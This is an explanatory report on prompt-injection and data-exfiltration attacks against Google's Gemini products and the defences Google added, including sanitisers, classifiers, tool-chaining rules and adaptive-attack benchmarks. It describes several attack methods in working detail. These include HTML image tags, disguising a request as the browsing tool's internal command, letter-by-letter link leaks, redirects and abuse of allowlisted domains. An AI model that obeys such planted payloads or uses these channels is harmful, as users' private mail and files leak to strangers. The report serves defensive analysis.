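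The AI Studio attack followed in August 2024. Rehberger found that Markdown images loaded only sporadically there. He could instead get the model to write an HTML image tag by requesting one in the payload, and the tag worked. AI Studio had no Content Security Policy to block it. Google's security team gave no date for a fix, so Rehberger publicly contacted a Google employee on X. Within 24 hours, AI Studio was showing such tags as plain text.

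A filter that recognises only Markdown or only HTML will miss the other. GeminiJack also used an HTML tag, and Noma reported it ten months after Google had fixed the same flaw in AI Studio.

Even after GeminiJack, Google released another product that loaded external images. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who found in November 2025 that Antigravity, Google's new code editor, could leak data through Markdown images. Google told the researcher that this was intended behaviour.

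| Product | When Google received the report | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 19 September 2023 | Confirmed a fix on 19 October 2023 |
| NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | Fixed on 18 April 2024 |
| AI Studio | By August 2024 | Fixed within a day of a public complaint |
| Gemini Enterprise | 5 June 2025 | Resolved by November 2025 |
| Antigravity | November 2025 | Called it intended behaviour |

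Google's teams seem to have fixed this leak separately in each product. If a single component had checked the answers of every Gemini product, the AI Studio fix could have protected Gemini Enterprise too.

### The Markdown sanitiser and link redaction

In its post of 13 June 2025, Google described two changes to how Gemini displays answers. One is a Markdown sanitiser that identifies images with external addresses and does not display them. The browser therefore does not request them from the attacker's server, however the payload is worded.

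The other change, link redaction, is more selective. Google checks links against Safe Browsing, its database of dangerous websites, and replaces those it considers suspicious with the words "suspicious link removed". In Google's example, these words replace an unsafe link in a summary of an email thread, and the rest of the summary stays.

Link redaction works well against known phishing sites but is weaker against data theft. Safe Browsing checks the site a link leads to, but the stolen data is in the rest of the address. The hotel's caterer probably has a legitimate website, and a link to it would pass the check even with the clerk's mail added to the address. A dishonest outsider without a website could set one up and wait, because SafeBreach found that a domain is classified as safe more or less automatically once it has hosted a harmless site for a while.

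Google also tells administrators that Gemini checks files for suspicious links before it processes a request. In most of these attacks, that check cannot catch the final address, because the model builds it only after finding the data.

In April 2025, Tenable's researchers reported an attack designed to get around image blocking in the Gemini app, so Google had probably introduced that defence some weeks before it announced the sanitiser. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) also describes links that went through a google.com address, suspicious answers that Gemini cut short and cases where it refused to respond.

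### What Google's statement about EchoLeak covered

Google said the sanitiser made EchoLeak's image method "not applicable to Gemini", but it was using "Gemini" to mean only Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. That definition is easy to miss because it appears in a parenthesis several paragraphs before the claim. It excludes NotebookLM, AI Studio and Gemini Enterprise. Noma had reported an image leak in Gemini Enterprise eight days before Google's post, though whoever wrote the post may not have known about that report.

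The meaning of "external" is also unclear. EchoLeak sent its data through an address on an approved Microsoft domain, which fetched the attacker's image on Copilot's behalf and so got around Copilot's Content Security Policy, according to Reddy and Gujral. Copilot was also supposed to remove unsafe links, but it missed those written in a less common Markdown style that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote.

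The equivalent attack on Gemini would use an image hosted on one of Google's own domains, as Rehberger's attack on Bard did. The sanitiser would stop it if "external" means anything outside the answer itself, but might not if the word means anything outside Google. Google does not define the word, and no published test of the June 2025 sanitiser shows which meaning applies.

The statement also covered only images. On the day Google published it, the Gemini app could still send a user's data to a stranger by another route, which Google closed five days later.

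Google (2025) listed the sanitiser in its 13 June Workspace release notes among defences "rolling out now" to all Workspace customers and personal accounts. Some users may therefore have read about the defences in the post before they had all of them.

### A request with nothing on the screen

The Gemini app has a browsing tool that opens web pages so that Gemini can summarise them. To open a page, the tool sends a request to the page's server, and that request can contain data just as an image request can. The sanitiser doesn't stop this because it checks Gemini's answer, which doesn't have to contain an image or a link.

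Tenable's researchers first asked Gemini directly to send the user's saved information to an outside website. Gemini refused the request as suspicious. They then opened "Show thinking", a feature that displays some of the model's reasoning, and saw the internal command that Gemini uses to start the browsing tool. When they wrote their request in the form of that command, with a placeholder for the user's information, Gemini filled in the placeholder and opened the page, which sent the data to Tenable's server.

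The example request in Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* contains a name, a city and a note about a confidential project. Gemini did not ask the user to confirm anything. Tenable rated the flaw high severity.

The test proves less about shared files. Tenable extracted saved information and location, not mail or documents, and it describes a prompt its researchers wrote for the test, not a payload in a file. The test does suggest that an attacker who got a payload into Gemini another way could have used the browsing tool to extract data.

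Such a theft may also leave a company fewer traces to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which ChatGPT's research agent read a planted email and sent data from the user's Gmail to an attacker. The agent sent the data from the provider's server, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or computer records. The same would apply to Gemini's browsing tool if Google's servers open the pages, which seems likely.

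Tenable reported the flaw to Google on 16 April 2025. Google said on 18 June that it had finished the repair, and Tenable confirmed the next day that its attack no longer worked. According to Tenable, Google now prevents data from leaving through the browsing tool during an indirect prompt injection, but Google has not explained how. It might check the address the tool is asked to open, or it might try to detect the injection. An address check would be more reliable because it would still work if an injection went undetected.

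More is known about Gemini's tool for opening addresses on Android phones. By the time of SafeBreach's notification attack, the tool relied on Safe Browsing to reject unfamiliar addresses and apparently refused any with parameters. Refusing parameters does more to prevent theft but may not be enough, because the part of an address before the question mark can also contain stolen text. SafeBreach doesn't report trying to put text there.

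SafeBreach got past the Safe Browsing check with a redirect, a standard reply that sends the browser to a different address. Gemini checked only the first address, which was on a domain rated as safe, and then followed the redirect without asking the user. SafeBreach used this to open a Zoom meeting and stream the victim's video.

### Links that need a click

If a chatbot won't load images, an attacker can make it display a link with the stolen data in the address. This attack requires a click, but it may still succeed often because people are used to clicking links in an assistant's answers.

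Tenable demonstrated this in the Gemini app. A malicious website added searches containing instructions for Gemini to the victim's Google history, which Gemini used to personalise its answers. When the victim later typed "Hello", Gemini replied with a link labelled "Click here" whose address contained the victim's saved information. According to Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025, and on 10 July, almost four weeks after the post about link redaction, Google said it was still working on it. Google eventually withdrew the vulnerable version of the model.

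A link that looks like a citation would be harder for a careful user to question than one labelled "Click here", which might look suspicious, because Gemini often lists its sources and users are supposed to open them to check an answer. According to a second-hand claim from March 2026, Gemini in Drive and NotebookLM could be made to produce such links carrying data from other documents. The claim comes without a named researcher, a description of the test or a reply from Google, so it is much weaker evidence than Tenable's work. It is plausible, because a payload in one document had already made NotebookLM leak the contents of another.

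Google has tried several ways to make links safer. In Colab, its online tool for writing and running code, clicking a link first opens a google.com page that asks the user to confirm the destination. Embrace The Red reports that links to Google's own domains skipped this page. Rehberger could therefore use Apps Script again, this time with a link containing the user's personal information and source code.

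A confirmation page also depends on the user noticing something wrong. The page shows the destination, but a long address full of plus signs and percent codes looks like many legitimate ones. If the user continues, the data leaves as before.

Google made a more thorough change to Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps engineers understand their cloud systems' logs. Tenable had made it put a phishing link in a log summary. Google responded by showing links in these summaries as plain text, which users can't click. They can still copy the address into a browser, but few would do that by accident.

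Cloud engineers can probably manage without clickable links in log summaries. Removing links from Gemini in Workspace would be a greater loss, because people use them to open the emails and files behind an answer. A compromise would be to allow only links to items that Gemini has retrieved. The software could check each link against the list of retrieved items, which would not include an address the model had made up. WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* recommends a similar but less strict approach, which is to block every address the model produces or check it against a list of approved domains.

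### Why the list of exits is hard to complete

Blocking an exfiltration channel is a strong defence because it does not rely on the model. A classifier that catches 99% of payloads misses some, and an attacker can keep rewording a payload until it works, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. Software that never loads outside images will not load one however the payload is worded. Willison also considers the ability to send data out the easiest of his three ingredients to remove, since an assistant without access to private data or outside content would not be much use.

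However, software that correctly enforces a list of approved addresses can still let data out if nobody notices that an attacker could use one of them. Both Superhuman and Salesforce had this problem. Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain and can record data from a simple request, so in January 2026 researchers made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form. Salesforce had approved a domain and then let its registration expire, and researchers from Noma bought it.

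An attacker may be able to steal data without writing it into a web address. Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already opened, so it seemed unable to put stolen text in one. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got around this restriction with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. The site instructed Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, and each request revealed one letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

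New tools add ways for data to get out that an old list does not cover. Antigravity included a browser the model could control, and PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows a poisoned web page getting the model to use it to steal a programmer's passwords and code. By default, the browser could visit only approved sites, but according to Willison these included webhook.site, where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.

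A tool can leak data even if it sends nothing directly to outsiders. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those messages could contain external images that loaded when the user opened them. Similarly, Google's Gemini could put private details in a calendar event that other people could read. Anyone adding a tool to an assistant therefore has to consider who can see the result and what other software will do with it.

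Google can now close a newly discovered channel faster than it could with Bard. Gavish describes a central Policy Engine that controls how Workspace handles web addresses and which tools Gemini may use together. Google can change the engine's rules through a settings update without retraining a model, although someone still has to find the channel first.

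## What did Google change in what Gemini reads and may do?

Filters on images and links act only after Gemini has read the payload and perhaps collected the data. Google has also added defences that act earlier. Suppose the hotel clerk asks Gemini in Workspace to summarise the quarter's budgets, and the search returns three files: the hotel's own budget, a colleague's forecast and the caterer's "Revised budget", which has the payload in a white paragraph. The payload now has to get past a classifier, reminders, the model's training and limits on what Gemini may do with its tools.

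### Checking the three files

A content classifier inspects the files before Gemini uses them. Google built its classifiers from a catalogue of attacks compiled with outside researchers, and was still introducing them in June 2025. What the clerk sees depends on how many of the files the classifier flags. Google gives administrators the wording of two notices:

| Files flagged | What Gemini does | Notice to the clerk |
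|---|---|---|
| All three | Gives no answer | "A security risk was identified and blocked" |
| Only the caterer's | Answers from the other two | "Some content was excluded for security reasons" |
| None | Answers from all three | None |

The first notice also appears if the conversation itself contains an injection attempt.

If the classifier works as intended, the clerk gets a summary of two budgets and the second notice. Gemini leaves out the caterer's whole file, including the genuine price list. This is safer than cutting out only the payload, because the classifier doesn't have to find exactly where the payload starts and ends. But the notice doesn't name the file, so the clerk may have to work out what is missing.

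The Gemini app may be stricter than Gemini in Workspace. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of several emails, one of them malicious, and may get no response. In Workspace, Gemini would leave out only the malicious email. Google does not explain the difference. A refusal protects the user's data, but it could also let a stranger disrupt the app by sending an email that triggers the classifier.

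The clerk sees no notice if the files are harmless or if the classifier misses the payload, as Google's detector did with Miggo's invitation. Google also writes in its post on these defences that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is for Gmail's ordinary filters, not for detecting payloads.

### Reminders and training

If the classifier misses the white paragraph, that paragraph enters the context window with the rest of the file. Google surrounds the content with instructions for the model to do what the user asked and ignore any commands in the content. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement". Its diagram also seems to show an extra reasoning step that can block a response after the classifier has passed the files. Google does not say whether this step is a separate check or just the intended effect of the instructions.

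Google can easily reword the reminders without retraining anything. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, similar warnings greatly reduced how often Gemini followed hidden text. But, as David C pointed out, reminders are only more text for the model to process.

Google also trains Gemini to ignore embedded commands while still carrying out the user's request, a process it calls model hardening. A hardened model would read the white paragraph, disregard it and summarise all three budgets, so the clerk would keep the price list. Google said this training made Gemini 2.5 much more resistant, and in April 2026 Gavish reported that attacks were succeeding even less often, with no loss of efficiency on routine requests. Neither post includes figures for these improvements.

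### Asking the user first

If Gemini follows the payload anyway, it may have to ask the clerk before acting. In Google's example, a user tells the Gemini app to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, shows their details and waits for the user to confirm. Google says risky operations like this one "may" trigger a confirmation, but it has not published a list of which ones do.

Searching the clerk's mail for messages about rival caterers would probably not trigger a confirmation prompt, because Gemini routinely reads mail for ordinary requests. Emailing the results to the caterer should trigger one, and a clerk who had asked only for a summary would then have good reason to refuse. The choice is much harder if the clerk did ask Gemini to send an email and the payload only added a recipient or a paragraph.

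A fixed dialog box that the software displays would be harder to manipulate than a confirmation question that Gemini phrases itself. SafeBreach's notification attack worked because the victim agreed to a request they had not heard or understood.

Google has extended confirmations to other companies' AI agents. Its servers that let outside agents use Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Workspace apps became generally available on 24 November 2026. According to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), these connections come with user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. These safeguards are especially important for outside agents, which may run on models that lack Gemini's training.

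### Rules about which tool may follow which

Gavish groups confirmations with web address filtering and "tool chaining" policies. All three are deterministic defences, which apply fixed rules and do not depend on a model's judgement. The central Policy Engine holds their settings. It also holds policies for "baseline tool calls", which presumably determine which tools Gemini may use at all, while the chaining policies limit how it may combine them.

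Gavish does not describe any particular chaining rule, so the one below is an illustration and may not match anything Google uses. Suppose the caterer's payload tells Gemini to find the hotel's acquisition plan and share it with an outside address. Google lists both reading and sharing a file among the actions that Gemini Enterprise can take in Drive. A rule could stop the theft by keeping track of what Gemini had read during the conversation:

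block if (outsider's text read) and (private data read) and (outsider can see the result)

| Gemini's next action | Outsider's text read? | Private data read? | Can an outsider see the result? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the hotel's budget | No | Yes | No | Allow |
| Read the caterer's file | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| Read the acquisition plan | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| Share the plan with an outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |

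By the third row, Gemini has followed the payload, but the plan stays inside the hotel. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the payload, so it works whether the attacker used white text, tag characters or polite English.

It would also block legitimate work, such as a clerk sending the caterer a counter-offer based on the hotel's budget, so asking for confirmation might be better than refusing outright. The software would have to determine who can see each result, which is not always obvious. In Miggo's attack, the stolen meeting details went into an event on the victim's own calendar. The software would also have to keep track of what Gemini had read from one message to the next. Otherwise, a payload could make Gemini read the plan now and share it when the clerk next said "thanks", as in the invitation attacks. An image in an answer is not a tool call, so Google would still need the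 Markdown sanitiser.

For urgent threats, Google can also use this engine to run pattern-matching rules, which Gavish calls "point fixes". An attacker can get around a rule by rewording the payload, so these fixes mostly give Google time to retrain its models.

Companies that build their own agents on Google's platform can add a more flexible check. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview feature in which a second language model checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request and rules the company has written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance team's agent opens a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete drafts from a folder called "Forecasts". The second model blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it and no rule allows it.

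This could stop misuse that nobody had thought to write a chaining rule for. But Google warns that the verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and it recommends a trial run before enforcing them. The judge also does not check streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes. Google calls both the underlying system and the one that controls Gemini in Workspace a "policy engine," but they are separate, and companies have to set up the former in their own cloud network.

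### Turning one attack into many

Google needs examples of attacks for its classifiers, reminders and model training. According to Gavish, the examples come from Google's own testers, automated attack software, reports to the VRP and published research. Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, record its technique and the harm it does, and assign someone to deal with it.

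A system called Simula then generates synthetic variants. It might, for example, translate the caterer's payload into other languages or change which data it targets. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and holds back others to test the classifiers. It also uses the variants to refine the instructions for defences that run on a language model, and to harden Gemini. Finally, it simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without the new defence and compares the results.

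Gavish writes that this workflow "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%". The figure measures how much attack data Google produces, or perhaps how fast, rather than how well Gemini is protected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google used to make 1,000 variants of ten known attacks and now makes 1,750. It has more material for training and testing, but the variants still cover only ten attacks, and the increase doesn't show how many of the 1,750 would succeed. Google's comparisons with and without each defence would help show how well the defences work, but Gavish gives no results from them.

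The value of those tests also depends on how Google divides the variants between training and testing. If it trains a classifier on some versions of the caterer's payload and tests it on others, a high score may only mean that the classifier can detect a familiar attack in different words. Testing it on attacks with no versions in the training data would better show how well it detects new ones. Gavish says that Google tests on held-back examples, but doesn't say whether it holds back every version of an attack.

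### Flows that run with nobody present

Workspace Studio lets employees build automated "flows" without writing code. The clerk could set one up to summarise every email from a supplier and post the summary in Chat. A malicious email could then reach Gemini without anyone asking it a question, and possibly without anyone watching.

*Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes four layers of protection. The first is a series of classifiers, including a "self reflection" check that compares the flow's instructions, the content it has retrieved and its output. Studio stops the flow if retrieved content has pulled it away from its task.

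The second layer limits what a hijacked flow can reach. Quinney says each flow gets its own identity, with only the permissions its steps need, so a flow that sends email through Gmail cannot open Drive. An attacker who took over that flow could still reach the owner's whole mailbox.

Google tells administrators that, by default, new flows have the same data access as the person who created them, and steps that use Gemini can search any Workspace content that person can read. The new identities may not have reached everyone yet, since Google notes that only new flows by selected testers appear on the page where administrators manage access. Until that changes, a hijacked Gmail flow may expose more than mail. Administrators can turn off Workspace search for Gemini steps.

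In the third layer, the flow's owner must approve steps that share data outside the organisation. According to Google's *Require approval for flows*, the default setting is "Let user decide", which currently requires approval every time. Google plans to let users approve such steps automatically, and an employee tired of the requests might well do so. Custom steps and connections to outside services default to "Never" because those features start switched off, so an administrator who turns them on should also check the approval setting.

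The fourth layer is data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which companies write to control sensitive information. One kind stops Gemini from reading certain content. If the hotel labels its acquisition plan "Financial" and blocks Gemini from files with that label, Gemini can't retrieve the plan, whatever instructions a payload contains. In August 2026, Google (2026) opened a public beta in which Gemini labels Drive files automatically. Google says these rules also cover the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, but not Gemini Enterprise.

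Another kind of rule checks each step of a flow before it runs. One of Google's examples blocks any step that would share data outside the organisation. It is similar to the illustrative rule above, but simpler because it doesn't depend on what the flow has read.

Rules that depend on recognising sensitive data have larger gaps. Google says these Studio checks do not scan files owned by people outside the organisation, or material that Gemini finds by itself. Text written by Gemini also loses its source's label, so a summary of a confidential file is not treated as confidential. A rule based on who will see the result avoids most of these problems, but it may not detect outside members in a group that has access to a Drive file.

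### Can a company keep strangers' files out of the search?

The caterer's payload would be harmless if the search left out the caterer's file. But Google documents no setting, in any of these products, that excludes files because an outsider owns them or because the user has never opened them. The documented controls divide content in other ways:

| Control | Where it applies | What it can exclude |
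|---|---|---|
| Search sources | Gemini in Workspace | All of Gmail, Drive and Docs, Calendar or Chat |
| DLP rules | Gemini in Workspace, the Gemini app and Workspace Studio | Content with a chosen label, wording or type of data |
| Drive filters | Gemini Enterprise | Chosen folders and shared drives |

The first control can't block the caterer's file without also blocking the hotel's own files. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* says that all four sources are on by default. If the hotel turned off Drive and Docs, Gemini would no longer find the caterer's file when the clerk asked a general question, but it wouldn't find the hotel's budgets either. Gemini would still read the caterer's file if the clerk named it or had it open.

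According to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*, Gemini can't read a shared file if its owner has barred the recipient from downloading, copying and printing it. The caterer owns "Revised budget" and won't set that restriction, but the hotel could use it to keep Gemini away from its most valuable files when employees other than the owner ask questions.

Gemini Enterprise comes closest to what is missing, because the hotel could limit Drive search to shared drives the hotel controls. Administrators can also exclude chosen folders, but that would help less because the hotel can't know in advance where a stranger's file will be. Neither setting affects emails or invitations.

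According to Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, Model Armor, an optional screening service, screens employees' prompts and the assistant's answers, but it screens files only when someone uploads them to the assistant. It might catch suspicious text in an answer, but it would not inspect the caterer's file when a search retrieved it.

A company that wants to exclude all outsiders' files from Gemini in Workspace therefore has to keep them out of Drive, which also stops employees from reading them. A setting that hides them only from Gemini looks technically feasible, because Drive already labels files that outsiders own. But a clerk who asked Gemini for the latest quotes would then miss the ones suppliers had shared that morning.

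## How well do the defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Researchers usually measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The same results can produce a high or a low rate, depending on what the researchers count. Suppose they try 20 payloads in each of 100 situations like the hotel clerk's, and in 30 of them exactly one payload works. The rate is 1.5% if they count attempts (30 of 2,000) and 30% if they count situations (30 of 100). The second figure is closer to what an attacker cares about, because one success is enough.

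The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when judged by automatic checks.

The choice of attacks matters most when testing a defence. In a fixed test, researchers write the payloads in advance and run the same ones against every model. An adaptive attacker looks at how the assistant responded and revises the payload until it works or the attempts run out. Real attackers can do this because anyone can open a Google account and practise there.

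### What revision does to the numbers

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares the two kinds of test on the same 1,024 tasks, in which AI agents handle web content containing payloads. The attacker started with the original payload and could make up to 64 attempts per task.

| Model | Original payload | After revision | After revision, goal was to alter the answer | After revision, goal was to change something in an application |
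|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The fixed test was a poor guide to which of these models would resist an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker beat GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 5, even though GPT-5.5 had looked about four times as safe on the fixed test. Kimi K2, which had looked nearly as safe as GPT-5.5, was the easiest of the four to attack.

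The last two columns are relevant to data theft because data can leave through the answer, in an image or link, or through an action, such as the calendar event that Miggo's attack had to create. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the second kind of goal much better than the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually failed to resist either.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in twelve popular defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get a model to break its rules. Adaptive attacks raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%, according to a summary in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report.

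A near-zero success rate in a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The defence may still be useful if it makes attackers work harder. Google argues that its layers of defence force attackers to use methods that are easier to spot or need more resources.

### How Google DeepMind tests Gemini

Google adopted adaptive testing before most of these results appeared. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates a Gemini model that can use tools to reach a user's data and must also read untrusted text.

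Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an attacker tries to extract private information from a user's conversation with the assistant. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, and Google measures each payload's success across varied conversations. A payload that works only when the user has mentioned a passport, for example, would score badly. Extracting private information this way is harder than making the model say something silly, as in HiddenLayer's poem test, and much closer to real data theft.

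Software generates the attacks. In a method called Actor Critic, a model controlled by the attacker generates payloads, and the system under attack returns a probability score for each one. The attacker can use the score to tell whether a failed payload came close. An outsider using Gemini normally sees only its answer, so Google's test gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage in this respect. Google does this deliberately, because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

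Outsiders could still attack Gemini 2.5 successfully, despite training that Google said had made it much more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which contestants tried to make AI agents carry out 37 harmful behaviours. The contestants succeeded with all 37 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13 in Claude Opus 4.5. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply met certain conditions, such as not revealing the injection to the user.

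These results don't contradict Google's claim. Training can make most payloads fail and still leave at least one that works for every goal.

Newer models are not always safer either. In *INFUSE*, with no added defences, attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.2% against a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, though the second figure comes from only 94 runs. The rate for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 41.9%. A company that switches to a cheaper or faster Gemini model may therefore lose some protection, even if the new model is a later version.

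### Gemini 4 against a team of AI attackers

By autumn 2026, the older tests were too easy to show differences between the best models. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), write that payloads from the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. But those payloads were written for earlier models, so the researchers built a new test to see whether an adaptive attacker could still succeed.

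They used Gemini to create 100 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains an attacker's instruction to record some health measurements, which the assistant also has a tool for. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant calls the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the details the attacker specified.

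Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers harmless goals because they wanted to measure only whether a model can tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. A model that can't do this might still refuse to email someone's passwords because it recognises theft. The harmless goals therefore probably make the attackers' success rates higher than they would be for obvious theft. Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. Miggo's theft also consisted of two ordinary steps, summarising meetings and creating an event.

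The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best payloads. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, which gave the group 320. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 attempts | Scenarios lost within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
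| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks much better than the Flash models did, but attackers still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Its resistance also depended heavily on which model the attacker used. With 150 attempts, attackers using Gemini Flash models almost never succeeded. Attackers using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded about 3% of the time. An outsider might do better by attacking with Gemini 4 Argon itself, but Kurakin and colleagues ran it without the safety classifiers that an outsider would face.

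Defenders can't count on this gap lasting, because attackers can use better models as they become available against assistants that companies have not upgraded. An attacker running on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 21% of scenarios, but an attacker running on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 69%.

Attackers also benefit from seeing the model's reasoning. Attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 8% of scenarios when they could read its reasoning, and in none when it was hidden. Tenable's researchers had similarly used "Show thinking" to find the browsing tool's internal command.

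### Do any of these tests use Workspace?

None of the success rates above comes from Gemini in Workspace. Kurakin and colleagues simulated tools for email, calendars and files but switched off the defences that Google places around the model, so in the main experiments Gemini had to resist the payloads on its own.

They left those defences on in one smaller experiment, attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's Vertex AI service. The 80 scenarios came from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that tests whether a payload can divert an assistant from office-style tasks. With 25 attempts at each scenario, the agents succeeded in six (7.5%). An older automated attack succeeded in two.

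That is far below the 99% for the same model in the main test, but the outer defences may not be the main reason. The attacker used a weaker model and had fewer attempts, and AgentDojo's goals are openly malicious, which makes the target model more likely to refuse. Google may also use different defences in Vertex AI and Workspace.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes closer to office work by testing models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Data theft is one of the attackers' goals. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, another recent Google model. This suggests that the model is hard to attack, but not immune. PromptArmor is a security company, so it benefits when such attacks look serious.

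Google runs simulated attacks on Workspace itself, but Gavish doesn't give their success rates, which are the figures a customer would most want to see. The success rate for a complete theft in Workspace is probably well below the rate for the model alone, because the payload must also be retrieved, get past the classifier and have an open exfiltration channel. Nobody outside Google can say how much lower it is.

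### What 1% means to someone who can send many items

Suppose that a payload works 1% of the time when Gemini reads it, and that every attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of n attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Payloads Gemini reads | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
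| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These odds are good enough for an attacker who can send email for almost nothing. Even much lower success rates add up over many attempts. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. If the attempts had been independent and every scenario equally hard, that would correspond to only about one success in 1,100 attempts.

However, Gemini has to retrieve an email before its payload can do anything, so sending 100 emails does not give an attacker 100 attempts. If Gemini retrieves only one in ten, the chance of success per email falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success from 100 emails falls to 9.5%.

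The attempts may not be independent either. If a payload fails against Gemini once, identical copies may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, a 1% success rate could mean that the payload always works against one person in 100 and never against the others. Sending the hotel clerk more copies would then achieve nothing if the clerk was one of the other 99.

This helps the clerk more than the public. If an attacker sends the payload to 1,000 people and Gemini reads it once for each, the expected number of victims is still ten (1,000 × 0.01), whether or not the attempts are independent.

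Attackers also learn, which makes later attempts more likely to work. In the public competition, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants may have found and reused effective strategies.

Kurakin and colleagues measured this effect. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies, and beat it in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the agents could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, they beat it in 95%. The simple formula would badly underestimate how often an attacker like this succeeds.

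If someone sends hundreds of suspicious emails, Google's filters may start blocking them, and Google can use the payloads to retrain its classifiers. A patient attacker would therefore develop a payload on their own account and send it to the victim only once it worked.

### Fixing the plan before reading the files

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders should not rely on model training alone. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, which limits what can happen if a payload fools the model.

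CaMeL uses two models. One writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any retrieved content, and the other reads that content but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before taking an action.

If the hotel's assistant worked this way, the clerk's question about budgets would go through these steps:

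1. The planning model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a plan to search Drive for this quarter's budgets, summarise them and show the summary.
2. The software runs the search and finds three files, including the caterer's.
3. The reading model summarises the files. It may believe the white paragraph's instruction to search the clerk's mail, but it has no way to do so.
4. The software shows the clerk the summary. It never searches the mail, because the plan doesn't include that step.

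Rewording the payload cannot add a mail search to the plan, however many times the attacker tries, which is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate in a test.

The payload could still make the summary wrong. It might also make the reading model, which has just read the hotel's budget, put figures from it into an image URL. The assistant would therefore still need a Markdown sanitiser or a rule about what an answer may contain.

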